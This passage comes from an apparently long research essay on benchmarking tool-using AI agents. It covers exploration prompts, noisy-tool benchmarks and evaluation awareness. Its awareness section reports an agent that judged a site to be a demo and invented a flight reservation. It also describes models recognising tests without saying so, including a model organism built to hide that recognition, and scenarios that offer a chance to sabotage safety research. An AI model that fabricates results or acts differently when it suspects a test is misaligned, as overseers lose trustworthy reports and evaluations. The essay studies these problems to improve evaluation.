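Researchers had seen similar effects in bandit tasks, which resemble the two-planet game. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 either that they were pressing buttons or that they were choosing advertisements for website visitors. In the harder version, which had five options, the best option gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The instructions were either neutral or included a hint to balance looking for better options with using the best one known.

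Only one combination of model and prompt worked well. It used GPT-4 with the button story, the hint, a summary of past results for each option, and repeated instructions to reason step by step. The main measure was how often a model never chose the best option in the second half of a 100-round run. GPT-4 failed in this way in 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, in 7 of 10 when the researchers added only the hint, and in none with the full combination.

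With ten runs each, the difference between 5 and 7 is too small to suggest that the hint did harm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of each change, because the changes seemed to interact. A longer test showed that the summary helped. Replacing it with a plain list of past rounds raised the failure rate from 3% to 12% of 40 runs. The advertisement story produced broadly similar failures, but the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times per prompt in that version.

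All these models are now old, but newer ones can also respond to the story in the prompt. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. One version of the prompt described the task as a bandit problem, and the others described it as choosing fields to farm or recommending clothes. The researchers measured regret on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst.

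When the options were labeled with random strings, which gave no hint about which was best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 in all three stories, the same as a standard bandit algorithm. Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.29 when told that it faced a bandit problem and 0.47 in the other two stories, close to the 0.50 expected from picking an option at random and keeping it. Ten runs per condition are too few to trust that gap on its own, but the counts of options tried also show that OLMo hardly explored unless the prompt identified the task as a bandit problem.

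The labels had larger effects when they suggested an answer. In the clothing story, OLMo's regret was 0.00 when the label "Highest" belonged to the best option and 1.00 when it belonged to the worst. Even Gemini's regret rose from 0.07 to 0.56 in that story when labels that drew on everyday knowledge pointed to the wrong clothes. A neutral benchmark removes such cues, but OLMo's results with random strings show that the story still matters without them.

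The way a result is expressed also affects how much a model explores. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every average reward, making them −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, yet the models generally tried more options. In a follow-up test, the researchers chose the model's first option for it and varied the reward for that choice. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to try another option when that reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect only with the everyday-knowledge labels in the clothing story.

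For the calendar tools, the choice of failure signal is therefore part of the test. A bare "false", an error message and a score of −1 could all mean that a call had failed, but an agent might stop using a tool sooner after one than after another. Ye compared only two signals, both expressed in words.

A warning that labels might mislead usually made the models try slightly more options, and adding "Make sure to explore" had a much larger effect. This usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, because the models spent turns on worse options. With an instruction to explore, the scheduling assistant might likewise find C sooner after a shift but waste calls when nothing has changed, so a designer who adds one should also test it on the no-shift control.

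A new story can also change the task by accident. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) gives button and advertisement prompts for the same kind of puzzle. Only the advertisement prompt states that the model will observe whether the user would have clicked each of the ads. Exploring has no benefit when the model gets feedback on every ad, so a difference in its choices might come from that statement instead of from the advertising theme.

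### Instructions in the card-sorting test

People's scores on the card-sorting test also depend on the instructions. In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) tested 16 healthy people and 46 patients with damage to one area of the brain, which was in the frontal lobes for 35 of the patients. Everyone first sorted 128 cards with the standard instructions. The examiner then told them that the possible rules were colour, shape and number, and they sorted 64 more. For a final 64 cards, the examiner also warned the patients each time the rule changed, but did not name the new rule.

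All groups generally improved with more instruction. In the three frontal groups that did worst, the number of completed rules more than doubled once the examiner announced each change. Many of these patients had already named the three rules unprompted during the standard test, so their trouble was in using them. They resemble an agent that has seen A and B fail and has listed C as an option but doesn't try it.

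After learning the three rules, patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes more often made one kind of error, a wrong sort after at least three correct ones in a row. They averaged 1.7 of these errors in the first 128 cards and 2.6 in the next 64, about three times the rate per card. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients think about something they had been doing automatically. These errors almost disappeared when the examiner announced the changes.

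Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice may explain some of the improvement. *Effect of instructional cues on schizophrenic patients' performance* (1992) avoids this problem by comparing patients who received cues at the start with others who took the standard test. The cues helped both the 24 patients with schizophrenia and the 24 with mood disorders.

Poor motivation doesn't seem to explain low scores either, at least among the patients in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in schizophrenia* (1992). Paying 46 patients with schizophrenia and 20 with other psychiatric illnesses to do well had little effect, while detailed instructions improved both groups' scores. The scores stayed above their starting level after the instructions stopped. *Maintenance of training effects on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* reports that patients with schizophrenia kept a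 similar gain for about six weeks, which suggests they had learned a reusable strategy.

Better instructions can make a test less useful for its original purpose. Stuss and colleagues conclude that announcing each change makes the card test less sensitive to frontal damage, because it removes part of what those patients find hard. In contrast, Ye's policy widened the differences between models, because it helped two greatly and the others very little. A designer therefore can't assume that extra help will raise every agent's score by a similar amount.

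Even without special cues, studies don't always give the card test with the same instructions. In *Training executive functions using an adaptive procedure over 21 days*, participants were told that the sorting rule would change. In *Plasma Phospholipid Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Associations with Neurocognition*, participants were told only to use the feedback to discover the rules. Both studies count errors made by sticking to an old rule, but only the first group was told that the rule would change, so the counts should be compared with caution. A Φ published without the agent's full instructions calls for the same caution.

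### Three explanations for a low score

An agent with a low Φ may be unable to adapt, may have had no stated reason to look for a working group or prefer one, or may have been hedging by calling several groups because extra calls carried no penalty. Φ alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and different explanations seem to fit different models.

Inability is most plausible for Gemini, which left out C on 52% of turns when C was working, even with the policy. MiMo did only slightly better, at 44%, but its misreading of failures remains a possible cause. DeepSeek always included C once given the policy of leaving broken groups, which fits the explanation that the text gave it too little reason to switch.

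GPT-5.5 looks more like a hedger. Under the default instructions, it completed most tasks despite its low Φ. An agent that called the working group and one other group on every turn would complete every task, with a target share of 0.50 and a Φ of 0.25 over two shifts. On the path ABA, GPT-5.5 had a target share of 0.52 and a Φ of 0.27.

Whether such hedging is sensible depends on prices that the instructions leave out. Suppose a wasted call costs c, and waiting for another round of results costs w. Calling all three groups at once wastes two calls on every turn. An agent that stays with one group until it fails wastes an average of 1.5 calls at each shift and waits for 1.5 extra rounds. If a shift happens once in 25 turns, hedging is cheaper when

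2c < (1/25) × 1.5 × (c + w)

which means that w must be more than about 32 times c. If calls are free, c is 0 and hedging is always at least as good. If each call carries a fee and the user doesn't mind waiting, it is wasteful. Ye makes a similar point, noting that extra calls protect against unreliable services but add delay and use up call limits, and recommends reporting completion separately from how many groups an agent calls.

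Other evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 wasn't hedging very deliberately. On the control branch, B had worked for 50 turns by turn 65, but GPT-5.5 made only 52% of its slot-finding calls to B in the second half of those turns. It also used the same set of groups throughout a period in only 9% of periods, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for both Gemini and MiMo. A fixed policy of checking every calendar would have produced much more regular behaviour.

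The order of calls within a turn could clarify this without new runs. If GPT-5.5 called A, B and C at the same time, the extra calls could have avoided a delay after a failure. If it called A after B had already returned free slots, the extra call could only have been a check on B's answer.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold for a score to reveal a model's choice. The model must make the choice itself, its choices must vary, and at least two of the options must lead to different average results. In one test, software handled most of a data-collection task and left the model to decide whether to retry or skip a failed request. The models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so the results couldn't show whether that decision mattered, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

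Completion rate does not meet the last condition for the choice between committing and hedging, because both strategies complete every task. Φ distinguishes them, but only because it penalises extra calls that the agent was not told to avoid. Zhang and colleagues recommend running simple scripted strategies through a benchmark before testing models. For the calendar tools, scripts that always call A, call every tool, or switch after a failure would show which strategies each score distinguishes.

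A few added conditions would help separate the explanations for a low Φ. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Added condition | Agent can't adapt | Agent had no reason to search | Agent was hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that exactly one group works at a time and that this can change | Still leaves out the working group | Starts to find the working group | Keeps making extra calls |
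| Charge a stated price for every slot-finding call | Still leaves out the working group | May make fewer calls without searching | Drops most of the extra calls |
| Do both, with clear failure messages | Φ stays low | Φ rises | Φ rises |

Neither the price nor the statement about one working group reveals which group works or that the agent should switch after a failure. If they raise Φ nearly as much as Ye's policy did, the agent can work out the strategy once it knows what the task rewards. If only the policy raises Φ, the agent can follow the strategy but probably doesn't find it on its own.

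The number of runs needed depends heavily on the model. Judging by the margins of error on the path ABC, detecting a change of 0.2 in DeepSeek's Φ would take about 50 trees with each wording, because its runs tend to either succeed or fail completely. GPT-5.5's runs vary so little that two or three trees would be enough.

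## What neutral wording costs in realism

Suppose the provider of an office calendar replaces an old service with a new one. The old tool's description might include a note that the service will soon close, a status page would announce the change, and a call to the old tool might return an error that names the new one. An agent that read the note or the status page could switch tools before a call failed. A cue-neutral benchmark leaves out all this text, so it tests the agent with less information than most offices provide.

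### What a neutral tool library leaves out

The examples in the table are invented, but all four kinds of text are common in real tool libraries.

| Text | Calendar example | What it lets an agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider name | "Reads calendars from Microsoft Exchange" | Use what it learned about that service in training |
| Version or deprecation note | "Version 1 closes on 30 June. Use version 2." | Switch before any call fails |
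| Status message | "Partial outage since 09:00" | Wait, or try another tool |
| Informative error | "Unknown field `participants`; use `attendees`" | Correct the call and keep the same tool |

Each of these is a confound in a test of learning from feedback, as the word "updated" was. But reading such text is part of office work, so Φ may underestimate how well an agent would do in real use if it handles notices well and unexplained failures badly.

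Removing informative errors also removes the decision an agent faces after a real failure, which is whether to try again, correct the call or use another tool. In Ye's environments, trying again never helps and the calls need no correction, so the only useful response is to switch tools.

Ye argues in defence of bare failure messages that they match the silent failures the test is about. Such failures do happen, since a service can fail long before anyone updates its status page. A neutral test is fair for that narrow case, but its score shouldn't be used as a general measure of how well an agent copes with unreliable tools. Designers also can't assume that agents would use the missing text well. Yang and colleagues' agents, for example, still adopted most of the false search results that carried a "low" reliability label.

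### Benchmarks with more natural failures

Some benchmarks keep failures closer to what agents meet in real software. One is ToolBench-X, which Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Function Calling*. It has 1,106 tasks in areas such as shopping, health and public services, most of which need four tools. A language model wrote the tasks and the tools, then changed the working tools to add one of five kinds of fault:

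- The documentation no longer matches the tool, for example because a field has a new name.
- Software between the agent and the tool drops or alters the inputs.
- A valid call times out or crashes.
- The tool returns the right value in an unexpected format.
- Several tools return incomplete or contradictory evidence.

Every faulty task can still be solved in at least one way. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 58% when the fault was in the output format and 26% when it was in the delivery of the inputs. But different faults affect different tasks, so some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves.

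Tian and colleagues also tested five models on 200 of the tasks to see why they failed. Without faults, scores were roughly 35 to 50 points higher. When an agent failed with the faults in place, the researchers either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without an explanation. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, which seems right. But because the explanation supplied the diagnosis, the gain shows only that agents can act on a correct one. It doesn't show whether they can reach one from failed calls.

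After a first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Models that retried more often weren't consistently more or less accurate, presumably because a second try can fix a timeout but not a renamed field. The retry rates also partly reflect the instructions, which told the agent to retry a failed tool or use another.

ToolBench-X can't distinguish learning from other reasons an agent might recover from a fault. Each task starts afresh with its own tools and lasts at most ten rounds, so an agent has no long run of success to unlearn and few chances to use what it learned from a failure. It might recover because it understood an error message, because training had made it persistent, or because it drew the right conclusion from several results. To tell these apart, a designer would need to test the same fault with and without the informative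 message.

ToolBench-X's leak check also has a different purpose from Ye's. A program searched the prompts, descriptions, error messages and hints for the final answer, and 54 of 1,250 candidate tasks failed. Reviewers then looked for answers that an agent could infer without running the tools. Neither step checks for text that points to a working tool, which ToolBench-X doesn't need to hide.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks instead of introducing new tasks. The researchers took the types of fault from logs of people using agents. Tool faults include failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant text. User faults include vague and contradictory instructions. A language model adds the faults by rewriting messages and tool results. The researchers refined that model's instructions to lower the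 performance of a strong agent, such as o3, as much as possible without making the tasks impossible, then used them unchanged to test every agent.

Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the score without faults. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool faults and to 0.72 with user faults. Failed calls were the most harmful tool fault. These figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy an ordinary user would lose, because the types of fault come from real logs but the wording comes from a model instructed to cause trouble.

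For most of the models tested, faults in the middle of a run did more damage than faults near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that by the middle, an agent is acting more confidently on what it has seen, and so takes a bad result at face value. That would resemble the trouble an agent has when a tool it trusts stops working. But the middle of a task also contains different steps from the beginning, and the benchmark has no rival tools with lasting differences in reliability, so an agent can't learn which one to prefer.

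Realism can also make a result harder to reproduce. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes of how agents handle private data in 12 routine office and personal tasks. The agents used widely available tool servers, some adapted, and received everything a server returned, relevant or not. Each institute built its own version of the environments from shared scenarios. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, the best model completed 58.3% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. The two versions differed in how they simulated the user and limited a run's length, so realism isn't the only possible cause, but a 23-point gap would obscure many of the differences between models in Ye's test.

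### Whether an agent suspects a test

Artificial text may also cause *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An agent that recognizes the office as imaginary might try harder than usual, or it might treat a broken calendar as unimportant and make up a free slot. Either way, its target share would be a poor guide to how it behaves in a real office.

Baek and colleagues saw something like the second response, but only rarely and in only one of the 12 scenarios, in which the agent books a flight through a web browser. In one run, after its card details failed a check, the agent said the site looked like a demonstration and searched for a test payment button. In another, the booking site wouldn't open, and the agent invented a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment" instead of trying again. It then started adding the flights to the calendar.

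In both runs the suspicion followed a failure, and in the second the agent settled on it instead of looking for a way around the problem. A test with unannounced shifts produces many failures, so agents have many chances to make the same excuse.

Ye searched the models' written reasoning for words about benchmarks, experiments and artificiality. Ye found no explicit mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment in DeepSeek's 35,095 reasoning items, and found them in 37 of MiMo's 44,240. Remarks that tool results were mocked or simulated appeared in 0.01% of DeepSeek's items and 0.31% of MiMo's (about 137 items). Ye gives no counts for GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

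These rates are low, but a reasoning item is a small unit. DeepSeek's traces start a new item after each round of tool results. MiMo's 37 mentions make up 0.08% of its items but come from 8 of its 273 episodes (2.9%). The episode rate is more useful because an agent that recognises a test once may act on it for the rest of the session. It would help to know whether those eight episodes had unusual target shares.

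The milder remarks may matter more than the explicit ones. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, labels remarks that call the situation a test separately from remarks about how the simulated environment runs, including "what the tools really do". MiMo's remarks about mocked results are closer to the second kind. An agent can use such a remark to explain away a failure, whereas an agent that only thinks it is in a benchmark has no particular reason to stop looking for a working calendar.

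### What a word search misses

Searching written reasoning for particular words can overcount awareness when a model uses "test" in an ordinary sense, as in testing whether a tool works. *Value Leakage* (2026) warns in its scoring guide that the word alone doesn't always count as awareness. The search can also undercount because, like a banned-term check, it misses paraphrases.

How much the model writes also matters. In the turn that Ye traces in detail, DeepSeek's reasoning includes "Failed. Freebusy." and "Done." Even thousands of notes like these contain few words, so finding no mention of tests is weak evidence that the model never suspected it was being tested.

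A model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines this as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge it in words. To study this in a controlled way, the researchers construct a model that marks its recognition with the symbol § and avoids any phrase about testing. A judge that reads only the text has no reason to connect the symbol with suspicion of a test. Because this case is artificial, it shows that such a judge can miss recognition, but not how often that happens with other models.

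Some models' reasoning isn't available to search for mentions of testing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for such mentions in scenarios where a model assists with AI safety research and has a chance to sabotage it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and in 26.5% when it didn't. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, and they don't treat the zero as evidence that it suspected nothing.

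Another method is to ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues showed models two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more likely to be the test. This measures whether a model can tell them apart when prompted, not whether it wondered if it was being tested while it worked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the suspicion a model states as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its ability to tell transcripts apart as probably closer to an upper bound.

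For some models, the two bounds are far apart. GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion in Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests, although its reasoning was only sometimes readable. But when asked to compare transcripts, it ranked the real one as more realistic 99% of the time. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models that have no audit count in Ye's test.

### Does more realism reduce suspicion?

Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. A request to help weaken a model's safety training might look like a test however realistic the environment is. To test the environment separately, they had a simulator re-create ordinary coding jobs from their own institute's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, with similar instructions and tools. Most of the models did worse than chance at telling these re-creations from the real sessions, and the best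 was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios in the same environment were still easy to spot.

This is mildly encouraging for the calendar test, since finding a meeting slot is an ordinary request. The environment would be more likely to raise suspicion, because it has 15 tools for one job, failures that return only "false", and up to 90 requests built from the same template.

Ahlqvist and colleagues varied realism in tests where one model simulates the user and the tools for another. In the more realistic version, the simulator drafted four candidates for each action and revised them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the candidate that looked most like real use. The researchers measured how often the model ranked the finished test as more realistic than a real transcript, so a rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

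That rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The models also voiced less suspicion, though GPT-5.5 had voiced little to begin with. Realism helps, but all four models could still usually pick out the test.

In coding tasks, the researchers also ran models inside the real harnesses people use. This raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%, without reducing the suspicion they voiced. The gains for the other three models were too small to be sure of. Ye's calendar test already runs its agents in a real harness, but these results suggest that a real harness won't be enough if the tools and messages look artificial.

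Making the tests more realistic also made them less faithful to their purpose. A judge scored each test from 0 to 1 on how closely it followed its instructions, and the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers traced the drop to GPT-5.5's criticism of the drafts, which took the test's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The same thing could easily happen to the calendar tools. If a designer asks a model to make a bare "false" more realistic, the model might well suggest "This calendar has moved to the new scheduling service." An office tool might return that message, but it reveals the answer. Any text rewritten for realism has to go through the leak checks again.

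None of these experiments varied only whether the wording was neutral or ordinary, so it is still unclear whether neutral wording itself makes models more likely to classify a transcript as a test. A designer could find out by running the same calendar schedule with both kinds of text, then asking a model which transcript in each pair looks more like a test.

### True notices, false notices and no notice

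A designer can keep the same tools, add one realistic piece of text, and control whether it is true, instead of removing every cue or leaving them all in.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for tool results. They kept the agent's prompt, tools and settings the same and made the results faithful, misleading or absent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer when search results were faithful, 22.3 when there were none and 4.7 when they were misleading. The agent therefore did better without search than with misleading results, which a comparison of only faithful and misleading results could not have shown.

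Calls to the calendar tools always return truthful results, and only the text changes. Every request comes with a one-line service notice. Up to turn 40, group B works and the notice is neutral, stating that the office has three calendar services. The harness then saves the session and continues it on six branches of 25 turns each. C replaces B as the working group on three branches, and B keeps working on the other three. In each set of three, one branch keeps the neutral notice, one gets a notice naming the working group, and one gets a notice naming A, which doesn't work. Because the notices change in the same way whether or not the working group changes, a new notice doesn't reveal a shift.

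The table gives target shares for four imaginary agents, all using B at turn 40. The first three follow fixed rules. The first uses only the results of its calls and stays with a group until that group fails. The second uses only the notice and makes one call per request. The third tries the group in the notice first, then goes by results. The fourth agent's figures are made up to look like a real model's.

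| Branch | Results only | Notice only | Notice, then results | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to C, neutral notice | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Shift to C, true notice | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shift to C, false notice | 0.94 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| No shift, neutral notice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| No shift, true notice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| No shift, false notice | 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

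Learning from feedback is visible under the neutral notice, where the shift lowers the invented model's score by 0.40 (0.85 − 0.45), compared with 0.06 for an agent that relies only on results. With a true notice, the shift doesn't lower the invented model's score at all. A benchmark that used only accurate notices would have given the model the top score for adapting, even though it had mostly read the answer in the notice.

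Trust in text is easiest to see when nothing has changed. B still works, so the agent's own results give it no reason to leave, and any drop under the false notice comes from the text. The invented model loses 0.30 in this case (0.85 − 0.55). The agent that tries the notice first loses only 0.04, because it makes one failed call to A and then goes back to B. That call is reasonable, because office notices are usually right and a sensible assistant would check one. It would be a mistake to keep believing the notice after the call fails.

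When a shift and a false notice come together, wrong calls to B suggest an old habit, while wrong calls to A suggest the agent trusted the notice. Some agents would try A anyway because it worked at the start of the session, so the neutral branch is needed as a baseline. If the invented model made 60% of its calls to A under the false notice and 10% under the neutral one, the false notice would account for about 50 of those 60 percentage points.

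An agent does best by using both the notice and the results. It scores 1.00 when the notice is true and loses very little when it is false, which is closer to what an employer would want. An agent that relies only on results scores 0.94 after every shift and gains nothing from accurate information. A test with only neutral text can't distinguish between these two agents.

As in Ye's test, branching reduces the number of turns needed. One tree takes 40 + 6 × 25 = 190 turns, compared with 90 for the two neutral branches alone. The estimate that detecting a difference of 0.2 for DeepSeek would take about 50 trees per condition assumed separate sets of runs. But branches from the same saved session tend to succeed or fail together. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 27 trees would be enough.

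Rounding up to 30 trees allows five for each of the six ways of assigning roles to the groups, for a total of 180 branches and 5,700 turns per model. That is about a third more than the 4,240 turns in Ye's main experiment. For a steady model like GPT-5.5, six trees, or 1,140 turns, would probably be enough. Testing whether a notice changes how much a shift lowers the score takes about twice as many trees, because it compares two differences instead of two scores.

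To measure suspicion in the same runs, the designer can open a copy of the session after a branch ends and ask the model whether it thinks it was in a test, as Souly and colleagues did with their transcripts. This adds only one question per branch, and the answer can't affect the scores because the branch is already over. If the model reports a test more often after a false notice than after a true one, the contradiction between the notice and the calendar may have revealed the test, and the designer should interpret the drop in target share more cautiously.
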